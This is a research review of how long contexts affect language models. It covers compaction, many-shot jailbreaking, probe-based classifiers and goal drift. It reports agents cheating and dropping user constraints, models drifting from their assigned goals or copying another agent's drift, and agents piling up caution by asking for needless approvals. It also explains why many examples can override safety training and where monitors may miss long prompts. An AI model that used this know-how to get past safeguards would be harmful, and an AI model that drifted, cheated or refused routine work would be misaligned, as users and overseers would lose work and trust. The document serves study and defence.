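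Agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context window, so losing the rules doesn't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to drop the rules, since a model in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to restate the rule against it. A later section covers whether long tasks change agents' behaviour in other ways.

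Compaction can also lose instructions from real users. Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding sessions between people and an agent, and identified 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change.

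An agent can often recover a lost requirement from the half-finished program on disk, but it can't recover an instruction like "don't touch the payment module", because an untouched module looks like any other. Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal stays fixed, no user interrupts, and the agent's progress is in files.

Losing the opening rules seems easy to prevent, because a scaffold can copy the user's first message word for word into every new prompt, and some already do. Instructions the user gives during the work are harder to preserve, because someone or something has to identify them among thousands of lines of output. A context window long enough for the whole session keeps all of them, though the model still has to follow them.

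### Why CompAct-Bench found larger losses

*CompAct-Bench* gives a much less favourable picture of compaction. It used 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three attempts. The researchers interrupted one successful run of each task 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through and had a model summarise the history in about a tenth of its length. An agent then continued from the summary and the original instructions. The same model finished every task of a given type, so only the quality of the summaries varied.

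The agent completed an average of 56.7% of the tasks across summaries from twelve models. Even with the best summaries, which came from Claude Opus 5, it completed only 68.5%.

Two features of the test probably make these losses larger than they would be in practice. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so repeating a single lost search might use up its allowance. Salle and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had hours to reread their files and redo work. Some summaries were also extremely short. The coding histories averaged 2,300 tokens at the first interruption, which left about 230 for the summary.

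When the interruption came late in the run instead of early, success at web search fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, while success at coding rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A search agent's evidence is mostly in its context, so a late summary has more to preserve, whereas a coding agent has already saved its work in the project's files.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave the coding agent the files as they stood three quarters of the way through, without the history or a summary, and it completed 71.9% of the tasks. With the original files and the same small number of actions, it completed 15.6%. So the files alone preserved most of the progress, and adding the summary raised the completion rate by another 14 points. For work like this, a longer window helps less than the length of the trajectory suggests.

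### Teaching a model what to keep and when to compact

Models can learn to write more useful summaries. *CompactionRL* trains a model on whole tasks, with compaction along the way, and rewards both its actions and its summaries if it succeeds. With this training, the open model GLM-4.5-Air went from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs described earlier, and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Both the trained and untrained models used compaction in these tests.

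Rewarding the summaries had a separate effect. When the researchers trained the model with compaction but rewarded only its actions, it scored 64.5% and 21.7%. In another test, they kept a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent scored 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified with its own summaries and 55.5% with summaries from a stronger model, Qwen3.5-27B.

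The best time for compaction depends on the stage of the work as well as the length of the context. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model decides when to compact. At regular intervals, the scaffold prompts the model to judge whether it has completed part of the task or is in the middle of something, and to quote evidence from its trajectory. The model then either compacts or carries on. On web search, this raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points over no compaction and cut the cost per question by 30% to 70%, without additional training.

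The guidance was essential. When the researchers gave models a summarising tool without guidance, some used it at bad moments and others hardly used it. In one experiment on maths problems, summarising at fixed intervals corrected 1,486 wrong answers but also turned 1,009 right answers into wrong ones.

The gains on maths, up to 18.1 points, call for more caution because models with compaction used far more tokens there than models without it, in one case 93,000 per question against 16,000. A fairer comparison is with compaction at fixed intervals, which used a similar number of tokens. Against that baseline, the four models' average gains ranged from 1.5 to 7.2 points.

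If an agent does better with summaries than with its full history, old search results and abandoned ideas evidently hurt its performance even when they still fit in the window, as the evidence on context rot would suggest. A longer window could make an agent worse if its old context is never cleared or compacted.

### The same model with a longer and a shorter window

Two of the training studies each compared a longer and a shorter window on a single model before the new training. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters, and *CompactionRL* tested GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion.

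| Model | Test | Longer window, no compaction | Shorter window with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | 49.2% (128,000 tokens) | 40.7% (32,000 tokens) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 49.8% (128,000) | 45.8% (32,000) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | SWE-bench Verified | 59.5% (160,000) | 59.8% (80,000) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20.6% (160,000) | 21.3% (80,000) |

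The small model scored 8.5 points higher on search and 4.0 points higher on coding with the longer window, but the larger model did no better. This fits the pattern in Salle and colleagues' results, where the newer models performed well with compaction and the oldest did not. But the two studies also differ in how many total tokens they allowed. Jiang and colleagues divided the same total of 128,000 tokens into up to four windows, while GLM-4.5-Air with compaction could use up to 320,000 tokens in total, twice as many as in its long window.

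Training can close some of the gap. *RECAP* rewards a model for writing summaries that lead it to act as it would have with the full history. After this training, the small model scored 62.8% on search with a 32,000-token window, close to the 63.8% scored by a copy with ordinary reinforcement learning and a 128,000-token window. On coding, the copy with the longer window scored 4.4 points higher. The *RECAP* model's search score stayed between 60% and 63% when the researchers changed its window to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

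### Longer windows or better models?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model six times on each task, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve has the form

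p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human working time, H is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure how much text an agent can handle. METR doesn't count a search through ten million words as a long task, because many people or models could divide the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs its history for that kind of work, so a longer context window could plausibly help.

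One comparison seems to support the idea that longer context windows let agents complete longer tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Anthropic had raised the window from 200,000 tokens to a million for the newer model. But the model changed in other ways too, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours. Salle and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 did as well on other long tasks when it compacted its context at 160,000 tokens, which would fit in the older window.

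Longer periods give better evidence. Anthropic's standard window stayed at 200,000 tokens from March 2024 until after the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Cotra estimates that the longest horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, they would have grown about sevenfold during the 20 months in which the window stayed the same.

The length of tasks that agents can complete kept growing after million-token windows became common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November 2026. Based on these measurements, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. The leading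 laboratories' context windows barely changed in length during that year, though models became much better at using them.

The horizons are too uncertain to reveal a small effect. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks, and METR (2026) noted in January that few of those tasks were still beyond the newest models. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

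A tenfold rise in a model's time horizon may be a large or a small improvement, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

As a rough estimate, suppose a model succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, and its odds of success are proportional to task length raised to the power −b. Then b is about 0.86. If a longer window raised the model's success on ten-hour tasks by 4.0 to 8.5 points, as it did for the small model in *RECAP*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time would rise from 10 hours to between 12 and 15. If that length doubles every 3.6 to seven months, the gain equals one to four months of progress. The gain could be smaller for leading models,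 which seem to lose less through compaction, or larger for tasks with much longer trajectories.

Window length still matters. With a 4,000-token window, the agent in the 200-step example would run out of room on its second step, and its summaries would have to be tiny. Agents probably couldn't do hours of work at all until windows grew from a few thousand tokens to a hundred thousand or more. Longer windows may also have helped produce the better models, since developers can train an agent on long trajectories only if the model can process them. Measurements of finished models can't separate that contribution from other improvements in training.

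### What a controlled test would need

A direct test would run one leading model on METR's tasks with windows of, say, 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens. The weights, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort, time limit and total token limit would stay the same. Researchers would choose a compaction method for the model at each window size, using separate practice tasks, and would also test the longest window without compaction. They could then fit a time horizon for each setting. METR's standard evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, so the four settings would take about 4,000.

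A comparison of context window sizes would need tasks long enough to fill the shorter windows, because otherwise the size limit would not affect the agent. VG and PS's main experiment compared the same agent with and without compaction on 100 software bugs. To deal with this problem, they separately analysed the pairs of runs in which at least one prompt grew long enough to trigger compaction. Compaction raised the success rate in those pairs from 41% to 53%, but made almost no difference in shorter runs. The window was about 49,000 tokens throughout, so the experiment measured the value of compaction, not of a longer window.

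Their results also show why such a test needs to record how each run ends. Of 200 runs without compaction, only two ended because the history outgrew the window. In 102, the model's reasoning in a single step used up the remaining room. A longer window would have given that reasoning more space, but some of it was repeating itself and might never have finished. The benefit of compaction also depended on the time limit. It disappeared when each run had at most 45 minutes, because one summary typically took 161 seconds.

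Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *RECAP* varies the window while keeping the model and total number of tokens the same, but only for a four-billion-parameter model and up to 128,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues used leading models and much longer jobs, but on only a few tasks, with compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Neither study measures a time horizon for each window length.

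A complete test would also need tasks in which a user adds or changes instructions while the agent works. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions from the start, and an agent can keep much of its progress in files. If a long window is most useful for remembering what a user asked for hours earlier, testing only on such tasks would underestimate its benefit. The test should therefore count how often an agent breaks instructions as well as how many tasks it completes, because an agent can finish a program but change a file that the user told it to leave alone.

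## Does a long prompt make safety training easier to override?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying can outweigh that training. Anthropic disclosed this weakness in April 2024, soon after context windows reached a million tokens, and called it many-shot jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The weakness is hard to remove because it comes from the same in-context learning that lets a company teach a model to sort complaints. Better training and separate screening systems have made the attack much less likely to succeed, but the studies that measured this used prompts far shorter than a million tokens.

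### Why examples can outweigh training

Anthropic tested Claude 2.0 with up to 256 examples. With only a handful, the model kept refusing. Beyond a certain number, harmful answers became more common with more examples, and the increase followed the same power law as learning from harmless examples.

One possible explanation is the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which a model uses examples to work out which task the user means. Safety training makes compliance very unlikely at the start, but it may not change how much evidence each example adds. If the odds of compliance start at one to a million and each example doubles them, they are about even after 20 examples. If further safety training lowers the starting odds to one to a billion, they are about even after 30. Real examples add less and less evidence, so more of them are needed in practice, but extra training still only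 delays compliance.

Overriding safety training often took fewer examples in larger models. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning. If so, safety training would be easiest to override this way in the models that could do the most harm, other things being equal.

A developer could prevent the attack by shortening the context window or by training the model to disregard examples, but users would lose the benefits of many-shot learning. The model therefore has to resist some examples and learn from others, and it can't tell them apart by subject alone. For example, a moderation team might fill a prompt with thousands of abusive messages, each labelled by type, so that the model can sort new ones, and the model should learn to apply the labels without learning to write abuse.

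Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compare the attack to fine-tuning a model on harmful answers, except that the change lasts for only one prompt. They recorded the internal numbers that two small open models calculated at the end of a harmful question. With one example in the prompt, these numbers resembled those for other harmful requests, and the model refused. With two, four and eight examples, they moved progressively closer to those for harmless requests, and with 16 they were among them.

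Their formula for this shift is approximately

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) × Σ ∇Z ∇Lᵢ

where ΔZ is the change in the internal numbers, N is the number of examples and η is a step size. The term ∇Lᵢ describes how fine-tuning on example i would change the weights, and ∇Z describes how the internal numbers respond to such a change. According to the formula, the examples push the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on them would. But it averages over the examples, so with a fixed step size, 200 similar examples would cause about the same shift as two. It may explain the direction of the shift, but it doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger.

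### Delaying the effect or flattening the slope

In the power law for many-shot learning, the error is high when the model is unlikely to give the right answer. For a harmful answer, the same measure shows how strongly the model resists, so call it R. Taking logarithms of R = C × n^(−a) gives

log R = log C − a log n.

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line. C sets the line's starting height, and a sets how steeply it falls. The table uses illustrative values to show how many examples it takes to reduce R to 0.25, where the probability of a harmful answer is 78%.

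| Change to the model | C | a | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Higher starting point | 8 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| Half the slope | 4 | 0.25 | 65,536 |
| Flat line | 4 | 0 | No number is enough |

Doubling the starting resistance makes the attack need four times as many examples. This gives little protection, because the longest context windows grew 250-fold between early 2023 and February 2024. Halving the slope helps much more, because the attack then needs 65,536 examples, which fit in a million tokens only if they average about 15 tokens each.

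In Anthropic's 2024 research, safety fine-tuning made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but did not change the rate at which adding examples made them more likely. The company trained a model to refuse requests that looked like many-shot attacks, and found that this "merely delayed the jailbreak". Classifying and modifying prompts before the model processed them worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic was still studying how such changes affected the model's usefulness.

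### Fine-tuning combined with input cleaning

A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) flattened the slope as well in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, which shares an author with the 2024 research. They combined fine-tuning with input cleaning, in which software strips a user's text of the special markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's, so that pasted text looks less like the model's own earlier replies.

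The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples. Some were attacks that ended with a proper refusal, and half of these had the form an attack might take once cleaning was in place. The rest were ordinary conversations and a small number of sequence puzzles, which let the model practise learning from harmless examples. They then tested the model with up to 48 examples of misbehaviour in the prompt, using three sets of harmful questions and a fourth set that tested for milder misbehaviour. The table shows the share of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate.

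| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Milder misbehaviour | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

When the prompt contained no examples, the same judge rated at least 95% of the original model's answers as appropriate on every set. The examples therefore caused most of the failures in the "no defence" column.

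On three of the four sets, resistance no longer fell as examples were added when both defences were used. On the first set it still fell, with a slope of −0.013, compared with −0.022 for cleaning alone. Ackerman and Panickssery project that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers on this set at about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the longest prompt they tested, but only about 3% of a million-token window. Even a much flatter slope may therefore not prevent harmful answers within current context windows.

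The defence did little harm to ordinary use. The fine-tuned model learned a new task from up to 64 examples as well as the original, and it wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it scored 7.73 and the original scored 7.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in long everyday conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original's replies better in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's better in 22%. The researchers attribute this to a change in style, and suspect that training on more varied conversations would reduce it.

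Ackerman and Panickssery believe their fine-tuning worked better than the 2024 attempt because it included attacks as they appear after cleaning. They also suspect that their model resists cleaned attacks partly because it is too small to make sense of the altered text. Cleaning alone may therefore protect a larger model less well than the table suggests.

### Adding a refusal at the end of the prompt

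Chen and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. It adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of every prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B with 32 attack examples, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. Putting the same example in the middle of the prompt lowered the rate only to 42.5%, and putting it at the start lowered it only to 58.0%.

The side effects were again small. Llama's score on a set of maths problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its score on LongBench v2, the long-document test described earlier, fell from 27.0% to 26.8%. In one test, it wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 9.0%.

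Larger models in the same study resisted the attack better even without the defence. With 256 examples, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Better safety training may have outweighed the tendency of larger models to learn faster from examples, but these models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report a 39.5% success rate on Qwen2.5 7B with 32 examples in one place and 256 in another. The importance of position also fits poorly with their formula, which gives the same total whatever the order of the examples. A simpler explanation is that the most recent text has the most influence on what the model writes next.

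### Is length itself part of the problem?

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that context length mattered more than the content of the examples. If so, in-context learning can't be the whole explanation, because a model has nothing harmful to learn from harmless text. Context rot could explain the rest, since a model that overlooks facts in a long prompt may also apply its safety training less consistently there.

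But length alone can't explain the results of the two defence studies. Adding a refusal makes a prompt slightly longer, yet it almost eliminated the attack in Chen and colleagues' tests. Ackerman and Panickssery gave their models long conversations in which the assistant had refused every harmful request, and neither the original nor the fine-tuned model gave a truly inappropriate answer. The content of the examples evidently matters most in prompts of a few thousand tokens, while length may also weaken safety training in much longer ones, so training a model to resist harmful examples wouldn't necessarily fix a weakness caused by length.

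### What developers rely on in 2026

The leading laboratories no longer rely only on a model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers, which are separate systems that detect harmful requests and answers, and later checks for misuse. Anthropic released its newest model in two versions in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets the version with strong added safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to the other.

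A classifier has an advantage against many-shot attacks because it only has to recognise a harmful answer, which is just as harmful after 200 examples as after none. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system cut the success rate of jailbreaks in general from 86% to 4.4%. But according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the system required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which limited its use in products.

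The second version works in two stages. A detector called a probe, which uses very little computation, monitors the main model's internal numbers during every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines the user's request and the model's answer together. The system adds about 1% to the computation, and in a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. In 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked across many requests.

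This design may be weaker against long prompts. Chen and colleagues found that many examples make a harmful question look harmless in a model's internal numbers, which the probe relies on. An exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier. Anthropic considers internal numbers much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's answers, and Chen and colleagues examined them in only two small models, so this weakness remains a possibility to test.

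Recent laboratory reports describe progress on long interactions but give few results broken down by length. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including across longer trajectories". For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company turned off the additional safeguards and attacked the model directly. Half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacking program not used in Astra's training, so the model couldn't have learned that program's patterns. Other attackers adapted to Astra's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports these results by the number of attempts, which doesn't show whether resistance differs between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens.

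Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 names holding to a safety judgement over a long conversation as an area for improvement. When simulated users tried to steer the model towards harm over a whole conversation, the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set if no additional safeguards were in place. It behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, which rose to 94% with the standing instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat application. It handled 99.3% of single requests on the subject safely, but Anthropic grades those by a different standard, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the effect of length.

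With the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 was much harder to misuse. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or potentially harmful cybersecurity questions, and the attacker got useful information on two of them.

Input cleaning and separate classifiers work only if the company running the model keeps them switched on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out and extend the context window beyond the length at which the developer tested the model's refusals. Safety fine-tuning is part of the weights, so it still offers some protection, but Ackerman and Panickssery point out that a user with the weights can undo it too.

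## Does a model's behaviour change over a long conversation or task?

A model can behave differently late in a conversation or task even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. It may lose track of what the user wants, drift from its assigned goal, refuse more or fewer requests, or continue bad behaviour already in its context. This varies greatly between models. Several newer models keep to their goals under pressure that made older ones drift, and some become more careful as a conversation goes on. Imitation of earlier text seems to cause more of the drift than length alone, though length can also change how often a model refuses.

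### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects models' performance. The study took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems, and split each one into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to collect 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds about one fact per message. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting, but it appears to be three until the user mentions the melting.

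The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using a small model to play the user. On average, performance was 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived whole. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

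Most of the decline was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile, a model's near-best result, fell by 16%, while the gap between the two percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess the missing details, give a full answer too early, and then rely on that answer when the real details arrived.

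The loss measured in the 2025 study has little to do with the size of the context window. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the problem appeared as soon as the instruction was spread over two messages. The instructions also remained in the context, whereas compaction can remove them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that models misread what the user means and don't lose any ability. They added a program that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions, which recovered a significant part of the loss. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so 39% is a poor estimate for current ones.

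### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent may also understand its goal at the start and later act against it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated investment firm. They gave the agent standing instructions to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but to pursue profit first as a temporary step. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agent then had to notice that the phase was over and return to its main goal for ten more steps.

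The researchers scored drift as

drift = φ_b − φ_e

where φ_b is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in an ordinary run, and φ_e is the share in the test. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the drift is 0.2. A separate score measured whether the agent failed to sell the stocks it had bought during the profit phase.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. The models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, and failing to sell old stocks was more common than buying the wrong new ones.

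In another version, the agent had one goal throughout but received news reports and investor emails in favour of a different one. When the agent was simply told that its goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the four models. Telling it that profit was its "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they stated the goal explicitly, almost no drift occurred over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1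 recovered consistently in every version of the trading test.

Newer models had more trouble recovering from a longer bad example. GPT-4o mini spent either 16 or 32 steps on a temporary goal and failed to switch back properly before a newer model took over. When it had spent 16 steps, both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently recovered within ten steps. When it had spent 32, only GPT-5.1 did. A company that passes a half-finished job from a cheap model to a better one may therefore pass on the cheap model's mistakes too.

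Some of this drift may be incomplete work rather than a change of goal. Many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when the instructions stated explicitly that its budget included existing holdings. Menon and colleagues still count the other models' failure to sell as drift, because those models were also given this requirement and had met it in other settings.

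A short test of obedience didn't predict which models would drift. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in its system prompt and the opposite goal in the next user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, yet it was among the models that most readily copied another agent's drift.

### Refusals as the context grows

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether context length changes how often an agent refuses harmful tasks. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and requests involving fraud, disinformation and other harms. They chose the easiest tasks, which all four models could complete when the prompt was short, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding.

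With random tokens added after the request, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the study's summary, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, then more often as the prompt approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

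These changes are hard to interpret as gains or losses in safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so it became less competent as well as refusing more often. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it could do little with the harmful requests it no longer refused. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A few refusals also came after the agent had started the task, when it might already have gathered information.

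Real conversations don't contain 200,000 random tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano did better when the padding was ordinary prose. The experiment is therefore mainly useful as a warning that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold for long ones. GPT-5's result shows that a large change isn't inevitable.

### Conversations with people in distress

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI made the statement as the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. It later introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra included mental-health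 conversations with simulated users, which can reveal failures that don't appear when testing with a single message.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 models through one such conversation. A simulated user sent each model the same 30 messages, one a day. He began stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually developed delusions involving AI. Four trained psychology students rated every reply. For some of the models, the table shows when they first treated the situation as a possible mental-health problem, when they began to do so consistently, and how often they advised the user to talk to the chatbot less or stop.

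| Model | First recognition | Steady recognition | Days advising less contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each mentioned professional help on day 3 and never again, which resembles the failure OpenAI described. But the user's condition worsened as the conversation got longer, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of clearer symptoms. It also included only one conversation per model.

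*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) compares five models' responses to concerning prompts after different amounts of the same conversation. 404 Media reports that the researchers tested the models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. The simulated user believed that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier responses overall and tended to get worse with more context. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer overall, and the same history led them to intervene more strongly.

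More context can help a model judge a request. A remark about living in a simulation could be a joke or a philosophical question when read alone. But a hundred earlier messages may show that the user is in trouble, which a model would miss if it processed each message separately.

Newer models also do better when they continue real conversations that went badly. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested other models by having them respond at successive points in excerpts from users' transcripts. According to Stanford's page on the project, every model encouraged delusions, flattered the user and facilitated harm less often than the original chatbot had. But results for discouraging harm varied, and delusion-related behaviour was still common. On four measures of it, Claude Opus 4.7's rates ranged from 12.3% to 51.8%, and Grok 4.20's from 62.3% to 85.3%.

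### Caution that builds up

Models can also become too cautious. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers from November 2026, has a section on keeping "caution from piling up". Signs of this include agents asking for approvals they don't need or holding back routine work. The guide advises developers to check the notes and rules their agents carry, as well as the standing instructions. Caution could plausibly build up when an agent records a warning after one risky step and later applies it to harmless steps too.

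The guide describes a practical problem but gives no measurements of how often it occurs or whether it grows with length. It also warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before finishing a long task, especially at lower reasoning effort. A user could easily mistake this early stopping for caution, because a cautious agent also pauses and offers to continue.

Persistent caution is useful in a crisis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a 12-turn conversation in which a user treated the model as a soulmate and spoke of "joining" it in its world. The model recognised a possible suicide risk and gave contact details for help. It kept doing so in later turns, and by the last one it was urging the user to call emergency services immediately. In another conversation, the user disguised plans for a cult as a commune or retreat. The model didn't recognise the danger and gave clear instructions,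 so it had no caution to carry into later turns.

### Can bad examples spread to other subjects?

The agents that inherited drift copied a mistake within the same task. A more worrying possibility is that examples of one kind of bad behaviour make a model behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when it results from fine-tuning. In the original case, a model trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

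Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that emergent misalignment spreads predictably. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then asked them 822 questions from other users' chats. Before fine-tuning, they used the model's internal representations to measure each question's distance from the average training question. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same weakened the effect by an average of 52.5%.

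Li and colleagues also used prompts, without fine-tuning, to make models adopt an evil character. The harmfulness of the answers did not vary with distance from the training data. An instruction to play a character seems to affect answers on all subjects, while fine-tuning has the most effect on subjects close to its examples.

It is uncertain which of these a long run of examples in the prompt would resemble. The previous section described a theory that such examples act like temporary fine-tuning. If so, hundreds of examples of bad medical advice should worsen answers about health more than answers about tax. If the model instead infers that it is playing a careless or malicious character, both should get worse. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking questions on topics more and less similar to the examples.

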